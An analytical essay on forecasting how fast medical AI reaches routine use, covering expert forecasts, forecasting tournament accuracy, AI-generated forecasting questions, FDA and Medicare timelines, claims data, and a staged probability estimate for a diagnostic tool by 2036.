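A Dutch team presented a smaller exercise at a conference in November 2026. Verwey, Sülz and colleagues, in *Fore Sighting the Adoption of Artificial Intelligence-Based Diagnostic Applications in Oncological Imaging*, asked 13 experts how likely hospitals were to adopt three kinds of AI for cancer imaging. The median estimate was 52.3% for software that spots lung nodules on scans taken for another reason, 34.3% for software that identifies types of brain tumour without surgery, and 25.9% for software that diagnoses bone tumours. The experts disagreed so much that the central 80% of the combined estimates spanned 55 to 63 percentage points. Those who worked in academic hospitals and were closest to patients gave lower estimates and narrower ranges.

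Nobody could score these forecasts as they stand, because the abstract gives no deadline, number of hospitals or minimum level of use. The 52.3% estimate is probably far too low if adoption means that one Dutch hospital buys the nodule software, and probably far too high if it means routine use in most Dutch hospitals by 2030. Different definitions of adoption may explain some of the experts' disagreement, since their estimates formed several clusters.

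The form of the answers causes another difficulty. Each expert gave a minimum, a maximum and a most likely value for the likelihood of adoption, and the researchers turned these into a distribution whose mean is

(minimum + 4 × most likely + maximum) / 6.

An expert who answered 10%, 50% and 95% would have a mean of 51%. If adoption is a single event, the Brier score depends only on that mean, not on the width of the range. If the experts were instead estimating the share of hospitals that will adopt the software, the whole distribution could be scored with the CRPS. A usable version of the question might ask what share of Dutch hospitals will use nodule software on at least half of eligible chest scans throughout 2030, outside trials and pilots. The national radiology association could supply the answer if it agreed in advance to collect the data.

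The best-known forecast in the Topol Review, a 2019 report on preparing NHS staff for digital technology, is that 90% of NHS jobs will require some digital skills within 20 years, or by 2039. The threshold is so low that we would learn little if the forecast came true, because a porter who checks a rota on a phone already needs some digital skill. A chart in the review shows how strongly ten technologies, including AI that interprets images, would affect the workforce between 2020 and 2040. Two of its dates, 2020 and 2025, have passed, but its projections can't be checked against NHS statistics because it shows the effects as shades on a colour scale.

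A scorer therefore cannot give the review a Brier score yet. The best available check is against particular services. By 2026, AI had not become part of routine reading in either breast screening or diabetic eye screening in England, so anyone who had taken the chart to predict an early change in those two services would have been wrong.

### How accurate the forecasters were

LEAP is too new to have much of a record, but one early result suggests that its experts were too cautious about what AI can do. In spring 2026, their median forecast was that the longest software task an AI model would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year would take a human expert 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, the evaluator METR reported 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos, so an increase of only 10% in the next seven months would exceed the forecast.

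An earlier tournament by the same institute has more results. In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters made predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the first 38 of 172 questions to resolve. Experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, while members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the typical participant. With so few questions, a modest difference between experts and superforecasters could easily have gone unnoticed.

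Individual experts and superforecasters failed to beat two simple methods, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat the "no change" forecast, but no evidence that it beat the trend. Organisers of adoption forecasts should therefore score both simple methods alongside the other forecasts. For weekly use of AI by teachers, for example, "no change" and "the same growth as last year" take a minute to calculate and may be hard to beat.

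Both groups underestimated progress in AI and overestimated progress in green technology. On four tests of AI ability, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the results that occurred, and experts gave 24.6%. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July. For the amount of carbon dioxide captured directly from the air in 2024, the median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

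This resembles the difference between capability and use in hospitals and schools, since an AI model can pass an examination without anyone building a plant. The comparison rests on a few outcomes in unrelated fields, so it is only a mild reason to raise forecasts of capability and lower forecasts of use. We also can't simply trust the most accurate forecasters about the distant future, because accuracy on the tournament's resolved questions showed no correlation with beliefs about risks by 2100.

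### Questions that AI writes

Detecting differences between good forecasters takes hundreds of questions, and writing them by hand is slow. Bosse and colleagues built a system that uses AI agents to write and check questions. For each of 2,500 pieces of text, mostly news articles, one agent searched the web and proposed up to seven rough questions, and another added precise criteria. Other agents then rated whether each question was worth forecasting, whether its wording was clear and whether an AI could find the answer. The system kept only questions with the highest rating on all three and removed duplicates, which left 1,499 of 14,073 questions.

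In January 2026, three copies of an agent running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro looked up the answers. On the 131 questions where they disagreed, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 gave another opinion. The system settled 436 questions as Yes and 1,058 as No, and cancelled five.

An expert forecaster then checked 100 randomly chosen questions by hand. Two had the wrong answer, and another two should have been cancelled. From this sample, Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%. They also estimate that 3.9% of the questions were impossible to settle properly, compared with about 8% on Metaculus. If 3.9% is right, the full set contained about 58 such questions. The system cancelled five, so it probably gave a Yes or No answer to roughly 50 that it should have cancelled.

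Wrong answers add noise to every score. If 2% of the answers are reversed, a forecaster who is certain and right every time will average a Brier score of 0.02 instead of 0. The gap between the two best AI forecasters in the study was 0.015. Both were scored against the same wrong answers, so their ranking is more reliable than either score, but the errors would still penalise a confident forecaster more than a cautious one.

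Expert forecasters judged the questions less favorably than the cancellation rate suggests. Of the 149 they reviewed, they accepted about 75%, called 17% trivial or uninteresting, and rejected 8% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed. Hand-checking is still useful, but at an average of 13 minutes per question, checking the full set would have taken about 325 hours.

Adler (2025), in *$1 Trillion into AI, and It Still Can't Ask the Right Questions*, is much more critical. Adler leads the question team at Good Judgment, which asked four AI models to write questions about the war in Ukraine. ChatGPT favoured questions about action by the United Nations, where Russia has a veto, so the answers were nearly certain. Gemini assumed that exact casualty figures would be available. Claude set a threshold of 50% for changes to sanctions without explaining how to measure them, and Grok wrote questions that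 often couldn't resolve until long after the fighting had ended. Questions about AI in hospitals could have all of these faults. For example, a threshold of "50% adoption" is meaningless without a denominator.

These findings are compatible because Adler judged the questions models wrote in response to a prompt, while Bosse and colleagues judged only the questions that passed their filters. FutureSearch's *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale* says that checking a question is much easier than writing a good one, which would explain why the filters help so much. Each company also has a commercial interest, one in selling AI forecasts and the other in selling human forecasts. Both tests used models from 2025, and newer ones may make fewer of these mistakes.

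Questions about hospitals and schools would be a harder test for the system. Its questions covered at most 11 weeks, and many concerned events that the press would report. The agents struggled when they had to use a search form, read a long PDF or show that something obscure had not happened. The share of GPs who use a piece of software is likely to be behind a search form or in a long PDF, if anyone publishes it. Sources can also disappear, and even in those 11 weeks one of the 100 hand-checked questions lost its data because the US government shut down.

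## How long medical AI takes to reach routine use

Forecasters now have data on several of the stages that an AI product goes through, though each study covers only one stage and its own set of products, and some count only the products that succeeded. These data are a better guide than the 17 years that medical researchers often say new evidence takes to reach patients. By that figure, a diagnostic tool first published in 2026 would reach patients in 2043, but the figure comes from vaccinations, drugs and check-ups in the late twentieth century.

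### Where the 17 years came from

The usual source is a paper from 2000 by Balas and Boren, in *Managing Clinical Knowledge for Health Care Improvement*. They took nine procedures, including flu vaccination, mammography and eye exams for people with diabetes. For each one they noted the year of a landmark trial and the share of patients who were getting the procedure at the latest count. They assumed that use had started at zero and risen in a straight line, which gave an average rise of 3.2 percentage points a year. At that rate, a procedure reaches half of its patients in

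50 / 3.2 = 15.6 years.

The time that a paper spends with a journal before publication brings the total to about 17.

The nine procedures spread at very different rates. On the same straight-line assumption, cholesterol screening would take about eight and a half years to reach 50%, and clot-dissolving drugs for heart attacks would take 45 years. Five of the nine had not reached 50% when Balas and Boren wrote, so nobody knew how long those would take.

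Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, reviewed 23 papers on how long medical research takes to reach practice and found that they hardly ever measured the same thing. Starting points included ethical approval, a patent and a first publication. Endpoints included a guideline and a drug going on sale, and only Balas and Boren measured to use in practice. Their 17-year total depends partly on how long textbooks and reviews take to recommend a treatment. For this they used the low end of the 6-to-13-year range in the study they relied on. Morris and colleagues calculate that the high end would have raised the total to 23 years.

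*How long does biomedical research take?* notes that two other studies also arrived at 17 years, but for different parts of the process. One traced the research behind advances in the care of newborns back through four generations of citations. The other gave 17 years as the upper limit for getting a drug from discovery to market. Morris and colleagues suspect that the figures agree partly because records don't go back far enough to reveal longer lags.

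The 17-year figure was widely repeated anyway. A well-known American report, *Crossing the Quality Chasm* (National Academies Press, 2001), gave it as "about 15 to 20 years". Of 135 recent articles that cite Balas and Boren, 77 referred specifically to the 17-year gap, according to *Does the "17-year gap" tell the right story about implementation science?* (Thomson, Zimmermann and Montesanti, 2025). The figure has held up reasonably well for the kind of practice it described. According to *So what?*, a later study of five cancer-control practices, including mammography and HPV vaccination, found lags of 13 to 21 years, with an average of 15.

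The 17-year estimate is still weak evidence about software. None of the nine procedures was a computer program, and most required thousands of doctors to change a habit individually, while a supplier of record systems can make a new tool available to all of them with an update. That suggests 17 years is too long for software. But Balas and Boren counted from a landmark trial, and most papers on medical AI report only how accurately a model handled stored data, which happens much earlier. The estimate could therefore be too short if the count starts from one of these papers.

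### Authorisation is quick and payment is slow

The FDA authorised 168 devices that use machine learning in 2024. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) reports a median of 162 days between application and decision. The middle half took between 106 and 230 days, and the slowest took 887. Almost 95% of the devices used the 510(k) route, which is open to products that resemble one already on the market, and took a median of 151 days. The other nine used the De Novo route, which is for new kinds of device, and took a median of 372 days. A tool that diagnoses something no authorised product can diagnose would normally need De Novo, so a year is a better starting estimate of its review time.

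These times cover only successful applications. They exclude the years of preparation before an application, applications that companies withdrew, and tools that nobody submitted.

Payment is much slower. *Time From Authorization by the US Food and Drug Administration to Medicare* (Sexton, Perl and colleagues, 2023) followed 281 technologies that the FDA authorised between 2016 and 2019. Medicare doesn't pay directly for 110 of them, such as surgical supplies and some software, and could pay for another 107 under existing arrangements. The remaining 64 needed new coverage, and 28 of them had it by the end of 2022.

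The paper's summary says that the 28 achieved coverage "within a median of 5.7 years", but that figure is an estimate of when half of all 64 devices would have coverage. The median wait among the 28 was under three years, since at least 16 of them had coverage within that time. The 5.7-year estimate comes from the Kaplan-Meier method, the standard way of dealing with censored cases. Each time Medicare covers a device, the method compares that one event with the number of devices still waiting and still under observation. A device from late 2019 that had no coverage at the end of 2022 counts among those waiting for its first three years, then drops out of the calculation as neither a success nor a failure.

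Sexton and colleagues handled the uncovered devices correctly. A median for the 28 covered devices alone would have made the wait look about half as long. But the estimate is imprecise. Its 90% confidence interval starts at 4.4 years and has no upper limit because too few devices got coverage. The method also assumes that devices that drop out have the same prospects as devices of the same age that stay in, so it doesn't separate devices that Medicare will cover late from those it will never cover.

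The paper also gives simple percentages, with 25% of the devices covered after three years and 41% after five. The five-year figure is too low because it is a share of all 64 devices, including those authorised in 2018 and 2019 that had not yet had five years to gain coverage. Coverage was lower than average for diagnostic devices, at 20% and 27%, though there were only about 15 of them.

These findings aren't specific to AI, since the 64 include laboratory tests and treatments. Sexton and colleagues also excluded software that doesn't fit any Medicare benefit category. They counted a device as covered once it had its own permanent billing code, but such a code doesn't guarantee that Medicare pays each bill. Morton, in *Medicare pays about one-third of radiology SaaS AI claims*, reports that radiologists billed Medicare for 53,586 AI services in 2023 and that Medicare paid for 17,014 (32%).

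### What billing claims show about use

Wu and colleagues looked for every AI procedure with its own US billing code. They found 16, of which only four had more than 1,000 claims by June 2023. Those four were also the only ones whose codes took effect by January 2021. Two of the 12 newer procedures had no claims at all. The median procedure had been billable for just 374 days, so most of the 12 are better treated as censored cases than as failures.

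Later studies used other sets of claims. Zhang, Jin and colleagues published one such study, *AI Software Among Commercially Insured Populations*, in July 2026. The table lists their count next to those of Wu, Morton, and the consultancy and law firm Manatt.

| Whose claims | Period | AI services | Share for coronary blood flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly people with commercial insurance (Wu) | 2018 to June 2023 | 91,510 | 74% |
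| About 16 million adults with commercial insurance (Zhang) | 2018 to 2023 | 14,133 | 75% |
| Radiologists billing traditional Medicare (Morton) | 2018 to 2023 | 83,392 billed, 39,535 paid | 91% of those paid |
| All Medicare patients (Manatt) | 2023 alone | 157,956 | Not given |

All of them show fast growth from almost nothing. Annual use in Zhang's data rose from 335 services to 6,939 in five years, but only about one adult in 1,900 had any of these services over the whole period.

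Most of the total comes from one product, Heartflow's software, which uses a CT scan of the heart to calculate how well blood flows through the coronary arteries and can spare some patients an invasive test. It has the longest record of any billable AI because its billing codes date from 2018. Zink, Boone and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in Medicare*, date its FDA approval to 2016. Wu and colleagues say 2019, but Medicare was already paying for it by then. Claims in traditional Medicare rose from 1,083 in 2018 to 12,363 in 2022.

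Even so, only 2.2% of patients who had a diagnostic CT scan of the coronary arteries over those five years had the analysis. Of the hospitals that did such scans, 17% ever billed for the analysis, and the median hospital among those submitted 30 claims in the whole period. The 2.2% somewhat understates use among eligible patients, because the company recommends the analysis only when a scan shows plaque. It's also an average over five years of growth, so the share in 2022 was higher.

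Growth has since sped up. Quartr's *Heartflow Q3 2026 earnings summary* reports 98,155 paid analyses in the third quarter of 2026, 89.5% more than a year earlier. That total includes a newer product that measures plaque, so some patients may be counted twice. Still, a straight-line forecast from the first few years of Medicare claims would have been far too low.

The Medicare total for 2023 needs a correction in the other direction. Claims jumped in the third quarter, and Manatt suggests the reason may be a Mayo Clinic clinical trial of software that checks electrocardiograms for signs of a weak heart. The software's billing code took effect in January 2023, and by the end of the year almost 40,000 Medicare patients had received the service, more than for any other AI except coronary analysis. Minnesota, where the Mayo Clinic is based, had nearly 13,000 AI patients per million Medicare members,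 while Vermont had 136.

If all 40,000 patients were in the trial, excluding them would cut the number of Medicare patients who received AI in 2023 from about 105,000 to 65,000. That is still 25 times the 2018 figure, but a forecasting question that resolved on the published total would have counted use in a research trial as adoption.

Claims also miss much of the use of medical AI. A hospital that buys an AI note-taker or a sepsis alert from its own budget doesn't bill anyone for it. Wu and colleagues add that Medicare pays for some stroke-detection software through a supplement to hospital fees, which doesn't show up under these codes. Zhang and colleagues couldn't see AI built into scanners or installed in record systems. Claims are therefore a poor measure of how common medical AI is overall. They are much better for a product that depends on a fee, because a clinic that uses it has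 a strong reason to bill.

### Tools that never arrive

All of these figures cover only products that someone had already submitted to a regulator or an insurer, and most published tools never reach that stage.

Chen, Li and Lin (2026), in *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models*, searched the medical literature up to January 2024 and found 6,188 studies of AI meant to support clinical decisions. A language model trained to classify maturity put 510 of them, or 8%, at the stage where a tool has approval or is in use. This share does not measure a tool's chance of success. One successful tool may be the subject of dozens of studies, which raises the share, while many of the other papers were recent and their tools had not had time to mature, which lowers it. The classifier's accuracy was above 99%, but even a 1% error rate over 6,188 studies would mean about 60 mistakes,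 equal to about 12% of the 510.

Deng, Zhou and colleagues object to the idea of a "translational lag" in an October 2026 editorial, *Translating machine learning innovations into clinical practice*, because the term implies a temporary delay. They argue that many research projects were never going to lead to clinical use because they end once a model has performed well on old data. They cite reviews that counted nearly 250,000 publications on new prediction models, 86 randomised trials of clinical machine learning, and 56 prediction models in use. Another review found that researchers had tested fewer than 1% of 10,462 algorithms on outside data.

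The two counts don't give a reliable success rate (56 divided by 250,000 is 0.02%) because the reviews covered different kinds of model and had different inclusion rules. Many of the 250,000 were probably student projects or statistical exercises that nobody planned to use in a clinic. The editorial's main point still holds and matters for scoring. As with drug approvals, the chance that a new tool reaches routine use by a deadline is the chance that it ever does, multiplied by the share of successful tools that do so in time. A study that looks only at successful tools measures that share, but not the chance of success.

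Suppose 10% of medical AI tools ever reach routine use, and half of those do so within six years. A study of only the tools that reached routine use will report a median lag of six years, but a new tool has only a 5% chance of reaching it within that time. The median lag for all tools is undefined, because more than half never reach routine use.

Recent successes make the lag look even shorter. A count made in 2026 of tools first published in 2020 can include only successes that took six years or less, because the slower ones haven't happened yet.

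### A forecast for 2036

Suppose that in 2026 a journal first describes an AI tool that diagnoses a disease from a scan, photograph or test, and its developers say they will apply to the FDA. What is the chance that US doctors will use it for at least 10% of eligible patients throughout 2036, outside trials and pilots?

The table splits the path to routine use into three stages, each conditional on the one before. All the percentages are judgements, and the last column gives the evidence behind them. That evidence is most limited for authorisation, because no study cited here follows tools from a first paper to an application.

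| Stage | Low | Central | High | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The FDA authorises it by the end of 2030 | 25% | 40% | 60% | Mostly assumption; a De Novo review takes about a year |
| It has regular funding by the end of 2033 | 15% | 30% | 50% | Medicare covered 20–25% of comparable devices within three years, but some tools fit existing codes |
| Doctors use it for 10% of eligible patients throughout 2036 | 5% | 15% | 35% | Coronary analysis averaged about 2% in its first five years of payment; AI eye screening was below 0.1% after three |
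| All three | 0.2% | 1.8% | 10.5% | Product of the rows above |

A forecaster who has to give one number should go somewhat above 1.8%, because the high estimate is much further from the central one than the low estimate is. With weights of 25%, 50% and 25% on the low, central and high values, the average chance is 2.3% if the errors at the three stages are unrelated. It is 3.6% if the errors all fall in the same direction, as they would if everything about medical AI turned out to be easier than expected. About 3% is reasonable. A tool could also miss an intermediate deadline and catch up later, which raises the chance slightly.

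The forecast depends as much on the definitions used as on the evidence. If the threshold is 50% of patients, the forecast is well below 1%. If the tool is picked at random from the journals and has no company behind it, its chance of authorisation might be nearer 8% than 40%, which would lower the forecast to about 0.6%.

Adding up median durations is a simple but unreliable way to forecast coverage. Three years to prepare an application, one for the FDA and 5.7 for Medicare total 9.7 years, which seems to give the tool an even chance of coverage by some time in 2036. Balas and Boren's 17 years is a sum of the same kind, and Morris and colleagues criticise the practice because it carries every poor estimate forward into the total.

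The arithmetic is also wrong. Suppose there are three stages with a median of three years each, and that a tool's chance of finishing a stage in the next month stays the same however long it has already waited. The medians add up to nine years. But delays have no upper limit, while a quick stage can save three years at most, so the median for the whole journey is 11.6 years. The chance of finishing within nine is only 34%. If 30% of tools also drop out for good at each stage, it becomes

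0.7³ × 0.34 = 12%.

Adding up the median time for each stage usually underestimates how long medical AI takes to reach routine use, because most medians leave out the tools that drop out along the way. The sum can also be too long when stages overlap, as they did in eye screening, where the FDA saw the trial results before any journal published them.

### Slow and fast routes

The 3% applies to tools that need both an FDA decision and a new fee. The note-taking software and sepsis alerts described earlier needed neither, or at least hospitals adopted them without waiting for either, and their use spread within a few years. Hospitals can sometimes adopt a diagnostic tool this way too.

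For a 2026 tool that could run inside a record system, a forecaster might give a 20% chance that a large supplier builds it in by 2030 and, if that happens, a 50% chance that hospitals use it for 10% of eligible patients throughout 2036. Multiplying these gives a 10% chance of both, with a plausible range of perhaps 2% to 30%. Both inputs are guesses, but the forecast is about three times as high as on the slow route, mainly because nobody has to create a fee.

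First-generation mammography software, which took ten years, falls in between, because it needed a fee but little new work. A tool that reads a scan which hospitals already take therefore belongs in the upper half of the slow range. One that requires a clinic to buy a camera or a scanner belongs in the lower half. Someone who doesn't know which route a tool will take, and who thinks that one in five will go through a record system, should say

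0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 10% = 4.4%.

### Does this history still apply?

One objection to these base rates is that they describe products much weaker than those of 2026. *Building Medical Superintelligence*, from Microsoft AI, describes a study published in *Science* in October 2026. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time and physicians with reference materials 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. Hospitals had much less reason to change how they work for a program that marked suspicious spots on mammograms.

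Eye screening, coronary analysis and every other tool in the claims data needed separate authorisation and payment. A general model isn't tied to one disease, so it could bring hundreds of diagnostic abilities into a hospital at once.

The FDA has signaled looser oversight, and payment has also improved. Medicare roughly doubled its hospital outpatient payment for the CT scan that coronary analysis depends on, from $175 to $357 in 2025, according to Heartflow. In January 2026 the software that measures plaque on those scans got a permanent billing code, and AuntMinnie's *CMS finalizes Medicare reimbursement for Caristo's coronary plaque analysis* gives the rates as $950.50 in hospital outpatient departments and more than $1,000 in doctors' offices. Private insurers have added coverage too. Heartflow said that by the end of 2025, plans covering about 75% of insured Americans would pay for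 its version.

The reply is that most of the delay was never in the model. AI eye screening spread slowly even after the FDA had accepted its accuracy. Coronary analysis took off around the time that Medicare paid more for the scan. Better evidence and a new product may have helped, but the timing fits the view that money was the main obstacle. And these payments are still exceptions. Cardiovascular Business' *Reimbursement expected to drive implementation of CCTA, coronary plaque analysis* reports that only two AI models in medical imaging had permanent billing codes, both for coronary CT. (Eye screening has one of its own.)

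As a rough guide, if a better model doubled the chance of authorisation from 40% to 80% and left the other stages unchanged, the central estimate for 2036 would rise from 1.8% to 3.6%. Doubling the chances of funding and use each instead would raise it to 7.2%, and doubling all three would raise it to 14.4%. So the disagreement is mostly about whether a much better model would also speed up funding and use.

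Sexton and colleagues found no statistically significant link between the quality of a device's clinical evidence and how soon Medicare covered it. After five years, Medicare covered 49% of devices with the best evidence and 28% of the others, so there may be a real effect that the sample was too small to confirm. Coverage varied more with company size. After five years, Medicare covered 68% of devices from larger manufacturers and 19% of those from firms with fewer than 200 employees, which is encouraging for a tool from Microsoft.

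Accuracy can also drop in a new place. In the studies Chen and colleagues reviewed, AI was right 82% of the time overall and clinicians 78%. In cities or countries other than those where the AI was developed, it scored 74% and clinicians 76%, with no significant difference. Those were mostly older and narrower models, and a general system may stay more accurate in new places, but hospitals will want to check. Simulated cases aren't enough for that check, because a real patient may leave out a symptom or miss a test.

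Lags can shrink dramatically when everyone involved wants them to. *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* examines why a vaccine might take 17 months instead of 17 years. During the pandemic, governments ordered doses before the trials had finished, and regulators reviewed the results as they came in. This is good evidence that historical lags aren't fixed. But it took an emergency to speed up the process, and the time saved came largely from funders and regulators, whose usual pace accounts for the base rates here.

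A forecast for a diagnostic product that needs its own authorisation and fee should rest mostly on the history. Stronger models and a more favourable payment system justify raising the 3% to about 5%, with a range from 1% to 15%. For a general model that doctors consult on their own phones, the fast spread of note-taking software and medical search is a better guide, because authorised devices are the wrong reference class.

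A 5% chance for one tool is also compatible with AI being common in diagnosis by 2036. If developers bring forward 50 such tools and their fates are independent, the chance that at least one reaches 10% of its patients is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ = 92%.

The true figure is lower, because most of the tools would depend on the same decisions by Medicare.
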